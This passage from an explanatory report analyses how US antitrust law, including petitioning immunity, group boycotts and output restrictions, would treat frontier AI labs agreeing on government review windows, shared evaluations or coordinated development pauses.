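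The administration's own goals further limit its leverage, because a government that is afraid of falling behind cannot comfortably threaten its own companies with long delays. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", arguing that China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is the two-lab game with countries as the players.

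It is hard to tell how far the June episode pushed the labs towards the August framework. The executive order had already called for a framework, so the labs would have been negotiating anyway.

Labs may soon have to weigh a voluntary deal against the prospect of federal legislation. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have called for AI legislation, though they may get little help from the White House. The more likely a strict law becomes, the more attractive a mild voluntary framework looks to a lab that opposes regulation. A lab that wants every rival to face the same rules may do better to wait for the law.

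### What the labs have said about slowing down

On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, the first frontier lab to do so explicitly, according to Axios. It did not offer to pause alone, arguing that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in a commentary by Downes, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In the game, pausing alone would have given Anthropic the payoff of 1.

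The following week Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation to oversee AI development. One of its goals would be to enable "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The proposal would move the decision to slow down away from individual companies, but it is unclear from the quoted passage how much say they would keep.

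On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They added that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier (text reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

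The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Some signatories wanted to go further. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. The companies did not issue the statement, but Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios.

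The most detailed plan from the head of a lab came on 12 September. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive gives two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models: AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He says that slowing down does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps:

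1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

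Each step deals with a different weakness in the two-lab game. Evaluators inside the companies make cheating easier to detect, an agreement or law changes what the labs choose, and international coordination covers competitors that US rules cannot reach. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination in the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Amodei also has much longer periods in mind than the ones under negotiation. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. At the four-month doubling time that METR found, a year is three doublings, while a 30-day review is a quarter of one. Even if every lab accepted the window in Executive Order 14409, it would give only a small part of the time he wants.

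Altman agreed within a day, writing that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, and SpaceXAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman had also told Fortune that the industry needed to put competition aside to deal with safety risks, and hinted at a coordinated plan (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to keep public confidence in American developers (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*).

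Amodei and Altman differed on how much permission they needed. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Constantin reported that he wrote that governments only had to permit the discussions, not take part in them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for Congress to act. Stan reported him saying that it would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs in *Buist* now rely on these statements. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI can let evaluators into its own offices without an exemption. It would matter much more if Altman meant that the labs should start agreeing on limits to their progress.

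### Where the companies' proposals differ

A lab can favour a slower pace in general without committing to any particular review rule. The table below is based on the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues. Microsoft's proposals date from 2023, so they may not reflect what it would accept now.

| Company | Who would review models | Power to block a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency | Yes, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Yes, with assessors assigned at random |
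| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision | No discretionary power; developers certify their own models | Yes, every year, by established audit firms |
| Meta | The government, during training | No | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft | A new regulator | Yes, through licences | As part of licensing |
| OpenAI | An existing federal testing centre | Not addressed | Yes, under state laws |

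The deepest disagreement is over what happens when a model fails. Companies can compromise on the length of a window, and 30 days lies between the 14 that some of them preferred in May and the 90 in the draft order. A compromise is harder to find between an agency that can block a release and a process in which developers certify themselves. A temporary delay that ends automatically might be one, but none of the five proposals, as summarised in the comparison, includes it.

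The labs also disagree about what an audit is for. Google wants auditors to begin by checking whether a company followed its own stated process, but a company with a weak process could easily pass such an audit. Anthropic's plan to assign assessors at random addresses a different problem, that a company choosing its own auditor may pick a lenient one.

These positions partly reflect different views of where the danger lies. In late July, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. The next day, Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a few companies and governments controlling the future, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Someone who fears concentrated power more than accidents has reason to distrust a regulator that can hold back a model, however short the review.

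Commercial position also matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the existing order, which suits the leader better than a lab trying to catch up. This is one reason the labs are accused of wanting rules that favour themselves, but it also means that identical review windows burden some labs more than others.

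### The calls for limits at the end of November

Altman and Amodei both returned to the subject on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic also delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

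In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Landymore, Altman added on X that the limits could rise as human abilities grow and confidence in safety measures increases.

Amodei's speed limit and Altman's capability limit would require different review rules. An evaluator could check a speed limit, such as a 14-day wait, using internal records of when a lab first used a model for research. To enforce a capability limit, the evaluator would need an agreed way to measure AI against people, and the labs would have to accept the result even when it kept a finished model off the market. Neither limit fits easily into a 30-day review before release, because that review doesn't cover earlier internal use.

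Anthropic's unilateral steps fit poorly with the two-lab game, which predicts that no lab will slow down alone. Amodei argues that careful companies benefit because recruits who join Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in adopting it. If he is right, a lab that grants 60 days alone gets a payoff of more than 1. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead. The steps so far are also small next to the year or two he hopes to gain, so they are weak evidence that any lab would accept a much longer delay without its rivals.

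## May competitors lobby and bargain with the government as a group?

Under US law, competitors may jointly ask the government for almost anything, including a rule that would drive another competitor out of business. But they may not agree among themselves to restrain trade, even if officials suggested it. Voluntary review rules are hard to classify because the labs help officials write them and then carry them out though no law requires them to.

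### Joint requests

Petitioning immunity began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), known as *Noerr*. Trucks were taking long-distance freight from the railroads, and a group of eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign for tighter weight limits and higher taxes on heavy trucks. The firm made much of its material look like the work of independent citizens. Pennsylvania truckers sued under the Sherman Act, claiming among other things that the campaign had persuaded the governor to veto a bill allowing heavier loads.

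The trial judge found that the railroads' sole purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but ruled for the railroads. It reasoned that an agreement to seek a law is very different from price fixing or a boycott, in which companies give up their own freedom to trade or take away someone else's. The Court also said that officials depend on information from people with a financial interest in the outcome, and that punishing joint requests would raise constitutional problems because the First Amendment protects the right to petition. It called the railroads' deception reprehensible but said it made no difference under the Sherman Act.

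*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that the rule covers requests to the executive branch. A miners' union and several large coal companies had asked the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for workers at companies selling coal to a federal power utility, high enough to make it hard for small mines to compete for those sales. The Court said that *Noerr* protects joint efforts to influence officials "regardless of intent or purpose". Lawyers call this immunity the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

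The doctrine gives large companies broad protection. Suppose Alder and Birch persuade the Commerce Department to take Cedar's best model offline with an export-control order like the one Anthropic received in June. Cedar loses a great deal of money, as Alder and Birch hoped. Cedar still could not recover damages from them under the Sherman Act, because officials decided to issue the order that caused the harm.

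### The sham exception

*Noerr* left room for one exception. Companies lose their protection if the supposed lobbying is "a mere sham" to cover a direct attempt to interfere with a competitor's business. Lower courts defined a sham in contradictory ways until the U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1993) set a test for lawsuits. Eight film studios had sued a Palm Springs hotel that rented videodiscs to its guests, alleging copyright infringement. The studios lost, and the hotel argued that their lawsuit had been a sham meant to suppress a competitor. Under the Court's test, anyone making that argument has to prove two things:

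1. The lawsuit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically have expected to win.
2. The litigant was trying to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself, rather than through its outcome.

A court considers motive only if the lawsuit was baseless. The hotel's argument failed because the law on videodisc rental was unclear when the studios sued, so their suit was not baseless. The Ninth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that would hear any appeal in *Buist*, applied the same test and also upheld the defendants' immunity.

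If Alder and Birch ask officials to extend reviews to Cedar's open-weight models because they want that rule, they are seeking an outcome. If they instead file one groundless complaint after another so that each investigation delays Cedar by two weeks, they are using the process itself to harm Cedar and may not care how any complaint ends. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar pattern in *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972). A group of trucking companies had allegedly opposed their rivals' applications for operating rights before agencies and courts, through rehearings and appeals, regardless of the merits. The Court held that these allegations described a sham. It also confirmed that petitioning immunity ordinarily covers requests to agencies and courts.

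How the 1993 test applies to lobbying is less clear, since a proposal for a new policy has no legal merits for a judge to assess. But a plaintiff would find it very hard to show that the labs' lobbying over Executive Order 14409 was a sham. The Supreme Court has said that a successful effort to influence the government "certainly cannot be characterized as a sham". Some companies reportedly wanted a window of about 14 days, and the president signed an order with 30 days instead of 90.

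*Noerr* tolerated deception in a political campaign, but courts have treated misrepresentation in legal proceedings as a possible abuse. Suppose two labs submit fabricated test results to get the NSA's director to classify a rival's model as a covered frontier model. The labs would call this lobbying, while the rival would say the director was applying a fixed standard to evidence, much as a judge does. Neither *Noerr* nor the 1993 decision settles who is right.

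### Restraints that the companies impose themselves

In 1983, about 100 private lawyers handled most of the court-appointed defence work for poor defendants in Washington, DC. The city paid them at most $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work. After lobbying failed to raise these rates, the lawyers agreed to take no new cases from 6 September until the city paid more. About 90% of the group took part. Within ten days, leading figures in the local justice system thought the system was close to collapse, and on 20 September the city council raised both rates to $35 an hour.

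The FTC charged the lawyers with price fixing and a boycott. They answered that they had been petitioning the government for a law. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defence, even though it was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low and that the increase had improved the representation of poor defendants. The lawyers were free to lobby and seek publicity, but not to withhold their services together until they got what they wanted.

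The railroads had gone unpunished for a much nastier campaign, but any restraint on the truckers would have come from the laws that the railroads wanted. The lawyers' boycott was itself the restraint, and while it lasted it would have done the same damage even if the council had never acted. So a useful test is to ask what would happen to customers if the government ignored the request. The joint letter to Congress from Alder, Birch and Cedar passes this test, but a promise to observe the 60 days while they wait for an answer fails it, because their customers would get new models late whatever Congress did.

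One reason to draw the line there is that officials who impose a restraint can consider the interests of people outside the industry, and voters can hold at least some of those officials responsible, whereas nobody outside the companies has to approve a private agreement. Also, if the protection for joint requests extended to the conduct that companies use to support them, little of antitrust law would remain, because any cartel could say it hoped its price would become official policy. The Supreme Court made this point in 1988, in a passage it repeated in the lawyers' case. Its examples included competitors who agree on a price and then propose it to the government as the proper level for regulated rates, and companies that restrict their output "to dramatize the plight of their industry". A joint slowdown meant to show Congress that AI needs regulation would closely resemble the second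 example.

If competitors act on a rule before the government adopts it, its later adoption does not make their action any safer. *In re Tamoxifen Citrate Antitrust Litigation* (2006), quoted in the legal handbook chapter *What encompasses petitioning?*, says that the immunity does not shield "anticompetitive action in advance of the government's adopting" an industry's standard.

The passage about cartels comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), which concerned a private standards body. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments routinely adopt as law. A company wanted the code to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Steel producers and their allies defeated the proposal at the association's 1980 annual meeting by recruiting new members solely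 to vote against it. The country's largest maker of steel conduit later claimed immunity, arguing that influencing the code was the most effective way to influence legislation.

The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that immunity depends on the "source, context, and nature" of the restraint, and that a private association whose members have economic reasons to restrain competition is not a legislature, even if legislatures often copy its work. The maker of steel conduit could therefore be liable for the effect the code had "of its own force in the marketplace". Under this reasoning, immunity can cover only part of a competitor's loss. Suppose Alder and Birch rig a private safety standard against Cedar, which loses $7 million in sales because businesses choose to follow the standard and another $3 million because a state writes it into law, making those sales illegal.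 Alder and Birch would have no petitioning immunity for the $7 million but a strong claim to it for the $3 million.

### Officials who encourage or approve

The labs can point out that the White House invited them, helped set the terms and announced the result. Oil companies tried a similar argument in the 1930s. A glut of oil from a new field in East Texas had pushed gasoline prices below the cost of production, and in 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which exempted companies from antitrust liability for conduct approved under an official industry code. The official in charge of the oil code told a committee that included an oil executive, "Our task is to stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis." In 1934 he approved four programmes in which major companies bought surplus gasoline from small refiners, although the Justice Department questioned whether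 the programmes were legal.

The major companies started new buying programmes in early 1935 without the approval the statute required, and continued them after the statute expired that June. Federal prosecutors charged the companies with fixing prices, and a jury convicted many of them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of 12 companies and five individuals. The Court said the companies had no immunity even if government employees had known about the programmes and "winked at them or tacitly approved them". Congress had specified how to obtain immunity, the Court reasoned, and accepting informal approval would let "virtual volunteers" make national policy.

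A lab's lawyer could argue that the ruling applies only when companies ignored a procedure Congress had created. Congress has created none for AI review rules, so the labs have not bypassed one. But the Court also said no group could use the oil companies' methods "without specific Congressional authority", which makes the lack of a procedure a problem for the labs. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to work with developers, but it does not mention antitrust law, and the president cannot repeal a statute by executive order.

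*Socony-Vacuum* also shows the risk of the labs treating one official's enthusiasm as the view of the whole government. One department had encouraged the industry to stabilise prices, and another prosecuted it for doing so. The labs may deal with several administrations before anyone challenges their agreements in court.

### Why *Parker v. Brown* does not help

The state-action doctrine protects restraints that state governments impose. It comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a California programme that limited raisin sales. Growers proposed the limits and voted on them, but the state adopted the programme and enforced it with penalties. The Supreme Court held that Congress had aimed the Sherman Act at private conduct and not meant to stop states from regulating their own economies.

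That reasoning does not extend to encouragement from the White House. The Court was unwilling to assume that Congress had taken away part of the states' own power to make laws. The president and federal agencies have no comparable power, so they can exempt companies from an act of Congress only with authority from Congress, as the Court made clear in *Socony-Vacuum*.

California had also done much more than encourage the raisin growers. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), private companies can use the state-action defence only if their restraint follows a clearly stated state policy and the state actively supervises it. The August framework would probably fail that test even if a state governor had issued it, because it is unpublished and companies may ignore it.

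A binding federal rule is different because the Supreme Court said in *Noerr* that a restraint resulting from "valid governmental action" does not violate the Sherman Act. One of the cases it cited concerned a federal order regulating milk. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in June because the Commerce Department issued a directive, so they could not blame an agreement between Anthropic and its rivals. They would have a much stronger antitrust claim if the department had merely welcomed a plan by five labs to withdraw their models together.

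### Joint comments and joint meetings

Joint comments on a draft order are the safest thing the labs can do as a group. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly sent joint edits to the August framework, and agreeing on what to request was a necessary part of that petition. It would not matter if they hoped the changes would hurt smaller rivals.

It is not certain that *Noerr* protects edits to a voluntary framework, because the decision refers to the "passage and enforcement of laws", and a framework that nobody has to obey is not a law. Courts would probably still treat the edits as petitioning, because the labs were asking officials to use the government's own staff and testing facilities in a particular way. The labs' private discussions while drafting are harder to protect. The labs can agree to ask for a 14-day window without telling one another when their next models will be ready or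 what they will cost, so a court could treat an exchange of that information as separate from the petitioning.

A joint meeting at the White House adds the risk that the labs will make promises to one another in front of officials. Suppose Alder's chief executive tells an official that 60 days would be acceptable, which is petitioning. If she then tells Birch's chief executive that Alder will wait 60 days if Birch does, and he agrees, the two labs have made an agreement with each other, even though an official was present. Under *Socony-Vacuum*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's presence at the 3 December meeting on deadlines gave the six companies no immunity.

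Under *Pennington*, judges may also admit evidence of the companies' lawful lobbying if it helps to explain the purpose of other conduct. A lab might therefore be completely immune for requesting a 60-day window and still have that request used as evidence that a later delay was part of a plan.

### Signing a common pledge

The companies have a weaker claim to immunity when they sign a common voluntary pledge such as the Joint Commitment. No law makes them keep it, so any restraint on competition comes from their own promises. President Trump's praise for the pledge would probably not help them, because a federal appeals court wrote in *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (2001), also quoted in the handbook, that "Passive government approval is insufficient."

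*Bedell* concerned the 1998 settlement in which the largest tobacco companies agreed with 46 states on payments and marketing restrictions. A wholesaler claimed that the settlement worked as a cartel. The court refused to apply the state-action doctrine because the states did not supervise the companies' prices, but it held that petitioning immunity protected the companies from antitrust liability for negotiating and signing the settlement. The Ninth Circuit also gave the tobacco companies petitioning immunity in *Sanders v. Brown* (2007).

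The tobacco cases are probably the labs' best authority for treating a negotiated deal as a petition. But the states were parties to the tobacco settlement and gave up lawsuits in return for the companies' promises. The published accounts of the Joint Commitment describe six companies making promises at the White House, with no legal obligation on the government's side. A signed contract between the government and each lab, with obligations on both sides, would be closer to the tobacco settlement. The separate testing agreements with NIST raise even fewer problems, because they do not require the labs to agree with one another.

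The labs could also argue that they had no real choice. The government had taken a competitor's products offline in June, and a company might reasonably have feared similar treatment if it refused to sign. If officials dictated the terms and threatened anyone who rejected them, the result would be better described as a government restraint. In the cases described here, the Supreme Court did not decide how much informal pressure would be enough. Public statements about voluntary commitments and "self-policing" would make the argument harder to win.

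Lawyers disagree about how much these gaps should worry the labs. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs can already do more together on safety than people calling for a waiver tend to assume, because several existing routes offer some protection and oversight. Felstead is more worried that legal uncertainty will deter the labs, and notes that Anthropic asked the government in 2024 for guidance on what antitrust law permits. A company without immunity has not necessarily broken the law, because a plaintiff still has to prove an unreasonable restraint of trade.

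### Side agreements about the review window

The labs have almost no claim to immunity if they privately agree on how to use a review window that the government has set. Suppose officials may examine Birch's model for up to 30 days but finish on day 12. Birch could release it the next day, but Alder, Birch and Cedar have agreed always to wait the full 30. Their agreement causes the remaining 18 days of delay, and they could not defend it by pointing out that the framework allows a 30-day window. In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), a company that bought metal for the Canadian government during the Second World War allegedly used that position to exclude a rival supplier. The Supreme Court refused to protect the company because Canadian law had permitted its purchasing decisions but had not compelled it to discriminate.

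The answer would change if the government ordered every lab to wait 30 days regardless of when the testers finished. All 30 days would then result from a government decision, and the labs would be immune even if they had jointly lobbied for the order.

A joint refusal to take part is harder to classify. If the three labs agreed to submit no models until the White House cut the window to 14 days, they would be applying pressure much as the Washington lawyers did. But the lawyers withheld a service that the city was paying for, while the labs would be refusing an inspection that involves no payment and could keep selling their models to everyone. A court might therefore find that the labs had not restrained trade. If they also stopped selling to federal agencies until they got the 14-day window, the case would closely resemble the lawyers' boycott.

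## When would an agreement on review terms break antitrust law?

If petitioning immunity does not cover an agreement between labs, the agreement's legality depends mainly on how much it restricts what each lab can sell and when. An agreement to share warnings about hackers does not reduce competition between labs, but a joint pause does because it stops them from releasing competing models. Courts have decided very little about AI developers, so the table below applies older cases from other industries.

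| What the labs agree to do | What each lab gives up | Test a court would probably apply | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share threat information | Some secrecy about security | Rule of reason | Low |
| Use common evaluation methods | Nothing, if it can also run its own tests | Rule of reason | Low |
| Keep a common minimum review window | The freedom to release sooner | Uncertain; per se if the delay is not part of a wider joint project | High |
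| Refuse to deal with labs that skip review | Some customers or partners | Per se if the group controls something that rivals need | High |
| Hold back a model when a rival's fails | A model that may have passed its own tests | Possibly per se | High |
| Pause all frontier development | Every new model | Per se | Very high |

### Threat information and common tests

Suppose Alder finds a series of prompts that gets its model to write working malware, and suspects that Birch's model has the same weakness. Alder sends Birch the prompts and a description of its fix. Neither lab has promised anything about prices or release dates, and both products become safer. In a 2014 joint policy statement on such exchanges, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

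The risk comes from what else the message contains. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers. They had not agreed to charge the same prices, but the Supreme Court still found the exchange illegal because it tended to stabilise prices in a market with few sellers. Frontier AI also has few sellers. If Alder mentions that it found the weakness in a model due out in March, Birch learns how long it can wait before improving its own model.

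Six large developers already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Felstead notes that very little is public about how the exchange works, so outsiders cannot tell whether it excludes commercial details.

Common evaluation methods are also fairly safe. Felstead expects them to improve the detection of dangerous behaviour and make results more consistent between labs, and pooled computing power would let smaller labs run tests they could not otherwise afford. Courts usually judge product standards under the rule of reason because customers benefit from being able to compare products. The steel-conduit case shows how competitors can rig a standard against a rival, so the process needs careful design, but the case does not make every shared test suspect.

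A promise to do no more than the common test would be much riskier. Cedar might want to run an extra test for biological risks and advertise the result. If Alder and Birch had made it promise not to, the three labs would have stopped competing on safety.

### A common minimum review window

A joint promise by labs to give evaluators 60 days before release restricts output, even though every model eventually reaches the market. Detroit-area car dealers agreed to close their showrooms on Saturdays and most weekday evenings. Customers could still buy any car on the lot, but at fewer times. The FTC found the agreement to be an unreasonable restraint of trade, and a federal appeals court upheld that finding in 1992.

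Labs could persuade a judge to use the rule of reason and still lose, as the NCAA did in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the 1984 case that Felstead cites for the rule against output restrictions. The NCAA, which runs much of American college sport, had limited each football team to six television appearances in two years, and the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia objected. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule because college football cannot exist unless the teams agree on some things. But it struck down the limits because they raised prices and reduced the number of games that viewers could watch, and the NCAA could not show that it needed them.

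Their best argument is probably that the window is an ancillary restraint, meaning a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a larger, legitimate project. Two people who open a restaurant together can promise not to open competing ones next door, because neither would invest otherwise. Alder, Birch and Cedar could say that a joint testing centre is little use if the public gets a model before the testers have finished. This justifies waiting for the results but not a fixed 60 days, because some models will take less time to test than others.

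The labs could also reduce the delay. In the earlier example, Birch wanted to release its model on 15 March but had to wait until 30 April. If the evaluators accepted a nearly finished version on 14 January, the 60-day window would end on 15 March and Birch's customers would not have to wait. This arrangement would be much easier to defend, although the evaluators would have to check that the final model had no important differences from the version they examined.

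### Refusing to deal with labs that skip review

A voluntary review window achieves little if one lab can ignore it and take the other labs' customers. The others might want to punish a lab that refuses review, perhaps by excluding it from shared threat warnings or denying it computing power. Denying computing power could be a serious punishment, since Google rents it out as well as developing models, and Nvidia, which signed the Joint Commitment, supplies many of the chips other labs need.

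A company can usually choose its customers, but competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone are conducting a group boycott. *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is a close parallel. The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. A manufacturer whose burner failed twice claimed that the tests were arbitrary, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court held that these claims, if true, would establish an antitrust violation, even though a safety seal for gas burners is a reasonable idea.

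The Court later narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), saying that judges should not automatically condemn a purchasing cooperative for expelling a member unless the group has market power or controls something essential to competition. A court would probably apply the rule of reason if three labs dropped Cedar from an email list of threat warnings, but the boycott could be per se illegal if the main AI chip suppliers agreed with those labs to stop selling to Cedar.

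Cedar's bad behavior might not give the labs a defense. In 1941 the Court condemned a guild of dress designers that boycotted shops selling copies of its members' designs. The guild had set up its own tribunal and fines. The Court said that even if copying had been unlawful everywhere, the designers could not jointly punish it. Individual customers have more freedom than the labs. A bank that decides for itself to buy only reviewed models has made no agreement with its own competitors or Cedar's, and if enough banks do the same, Cedar has a strong reason to accept review.

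### Coordinated pauses

The last two agreements in the table would stop labs from releasing models that might be ready. What Felstead calls the most developed plan for a pause dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps:

1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, does not release it, and also pauses similar models.
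3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. Researchers find out why the model failed and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes when the models meet set safety thresholds.

Suppose Alder's new model fails a test for designing pathogens on 1 June. Alder pauses, and on 3 June Birch and Cedar learn of the failure and pause too. Although Birch's model hasn't failed any test, Birch may have to stop training it, delay its release, withhold related research and restrict access to similar models already on the market. Restricting models already on the market makes a damages claim easier to prove, because customers know what the product was worth to them before they lost it.

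Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a result has to be or how alike two models must be to count as similar. They mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures of similarity. Labs that compared these details directly would be sharing some of their most valuable secrets, which would create a second antitrust problem in addition to the pause itself.

They describe four versions of the scheme, and the legal risk differs greatly between them:

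- **Public pressure.** Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and may face public criticism if it does not. Felstead sees little antitrust risk because the developers have not agreed on anything.
- **A collective agreement.** Developers promise one another to pause under stated conditions. This is an output restriction in form, and a court could find it per se illegal.
- **A shared auditor.** Each developer signs a separate contract with one auditor, which tests everyone's models and tells the others to pause when one fails. Felstead thinks this is more defensible, but it still lets one company's failure suppress another company's output.
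- **A legal requirement.** The government makes developers run the tests and pause if a model fails. This largely removes the antitrust problem.

The shared auditor is useful mainly because it can compare confidential details without passing them on. Even with separate contracts, a court could still find an agreement between the labs if each lab signed on the understanding that its rivals would too. A narrower trigger would lower the risk further. When Alder's model fails, the auditor could immediately run the same test on Birch's model and require Birch to pause only if its model also fails. Birch would then be responding to a fault in its own product. However, the auditor would miss any danger in Birch's model that the test could not detect.

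Nobody seems to have tried the weakest version, which relies on public pressure, for long enough to know whether it works, but the nearest precedent is discouraging. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Felstead points out that it gathered tens of thousands of signatures but no lab paused. Expert opinion was not the obstacle, since Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

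A lab that pauses needs to know that its rivals have stopped too. In a June 2026 essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic said that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and that labs in several countries would have to verify one another's compliance. Each of these features would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

| Feature of the pause | Why the labs need it | What a plaintiff could prove with it |
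|---|---|---|
| Written conditions for stopping and resuming | Everyone knows when to pause | The labs had an agreement, with specific terms |
| Notice when a model fails | Rivals know that they must stop | Competitors told one another when to hold back products |
| Inspections | No lab can continue training in secret | Each lab relied on the others to stop |
| Penalties | Cheating costs more than it gains | The labs expected compliance and meant to enforce it |

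A plaintiff's lawyer would first ask for any contract clause that imposed penalties. Labs could make the agreement harder to prove by keeping it informal, but then nobody would trust the pause, and the secrecy would make the labs look more like a cartel. Felstead concludes that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause under current law, even if the labs solve the technical problem of verifying it.

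### Would the risk of a catastrophe justify the delay?

Labs that agreed to a delay would say they did so to prevent a disaster. The main obstacle to this argument is *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court called the engineers' safety defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court also said that companies that believe competition is unsuited to their industry should ask Congress for an exemption.

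Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and spread over many people, most of whom are not party to any transaction with a lab. A court might therefore be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test.

This argument is stronger than it may first appear, even though the engineers' case also involved danger to outsiders, since a bridge can fall on people who didn't choose its designer. The Court reasoned that customers who can choose between competing offers will consider quality and safety as well as price. That works reasonably well for a client who would own the collapsed building. But a chatbot subscriber would suffer only a tiny share of the damage from a pandemic that the chatbot helped someone start, and so has little reason to pay more to prevent it.

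In the earlier example, the 60-day delay cost subscribers $30 million. Suppose it also lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by one in a thousand. The expected benefit is $100 million, so society gains $70 million. But nearly all of the benefit goes to people who are not customers, and a court that followed *Professional Engineers* strictly would count the $30 million loss and almost none of the benefit.

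However, Felstead says the Sherman Act reflects Congress's judgment that competition produces better outcomes, and judges seem unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for one industry. To accept this, they would also have to decide how likely an AI catastrophe is, which experts dispute, and every industry with a safety problem would then have a reason to ask for the same treatment.

Later cases leave a little room for arguments based on social benefit. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the Justice Department had challenged an agreement among leading universities to offer students the same financial aid. A federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider more fully the claim that the agreement helped poorer students attend. But those students were the universities' customers, so the benefit counted under ordinary competition analysis. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021),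 the Supreme Court unanimously refused to give college sport special treatment for its social aims and again said such arguments should go to Congress.

A serious risk to outsiders might therefore help the labs persuade a court to use the rule of reason, but it probably would not outweigh the harm to customers. The risk could matter more when a judge chooses the remedy. Courts consider the public interest before granting an injunction, and a judge could well refuse to order a lab to resume work on a model that evaluators thought dangerous. The labs would still have to pay damages if customers proved a violation and a loss.

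### The smog-control case

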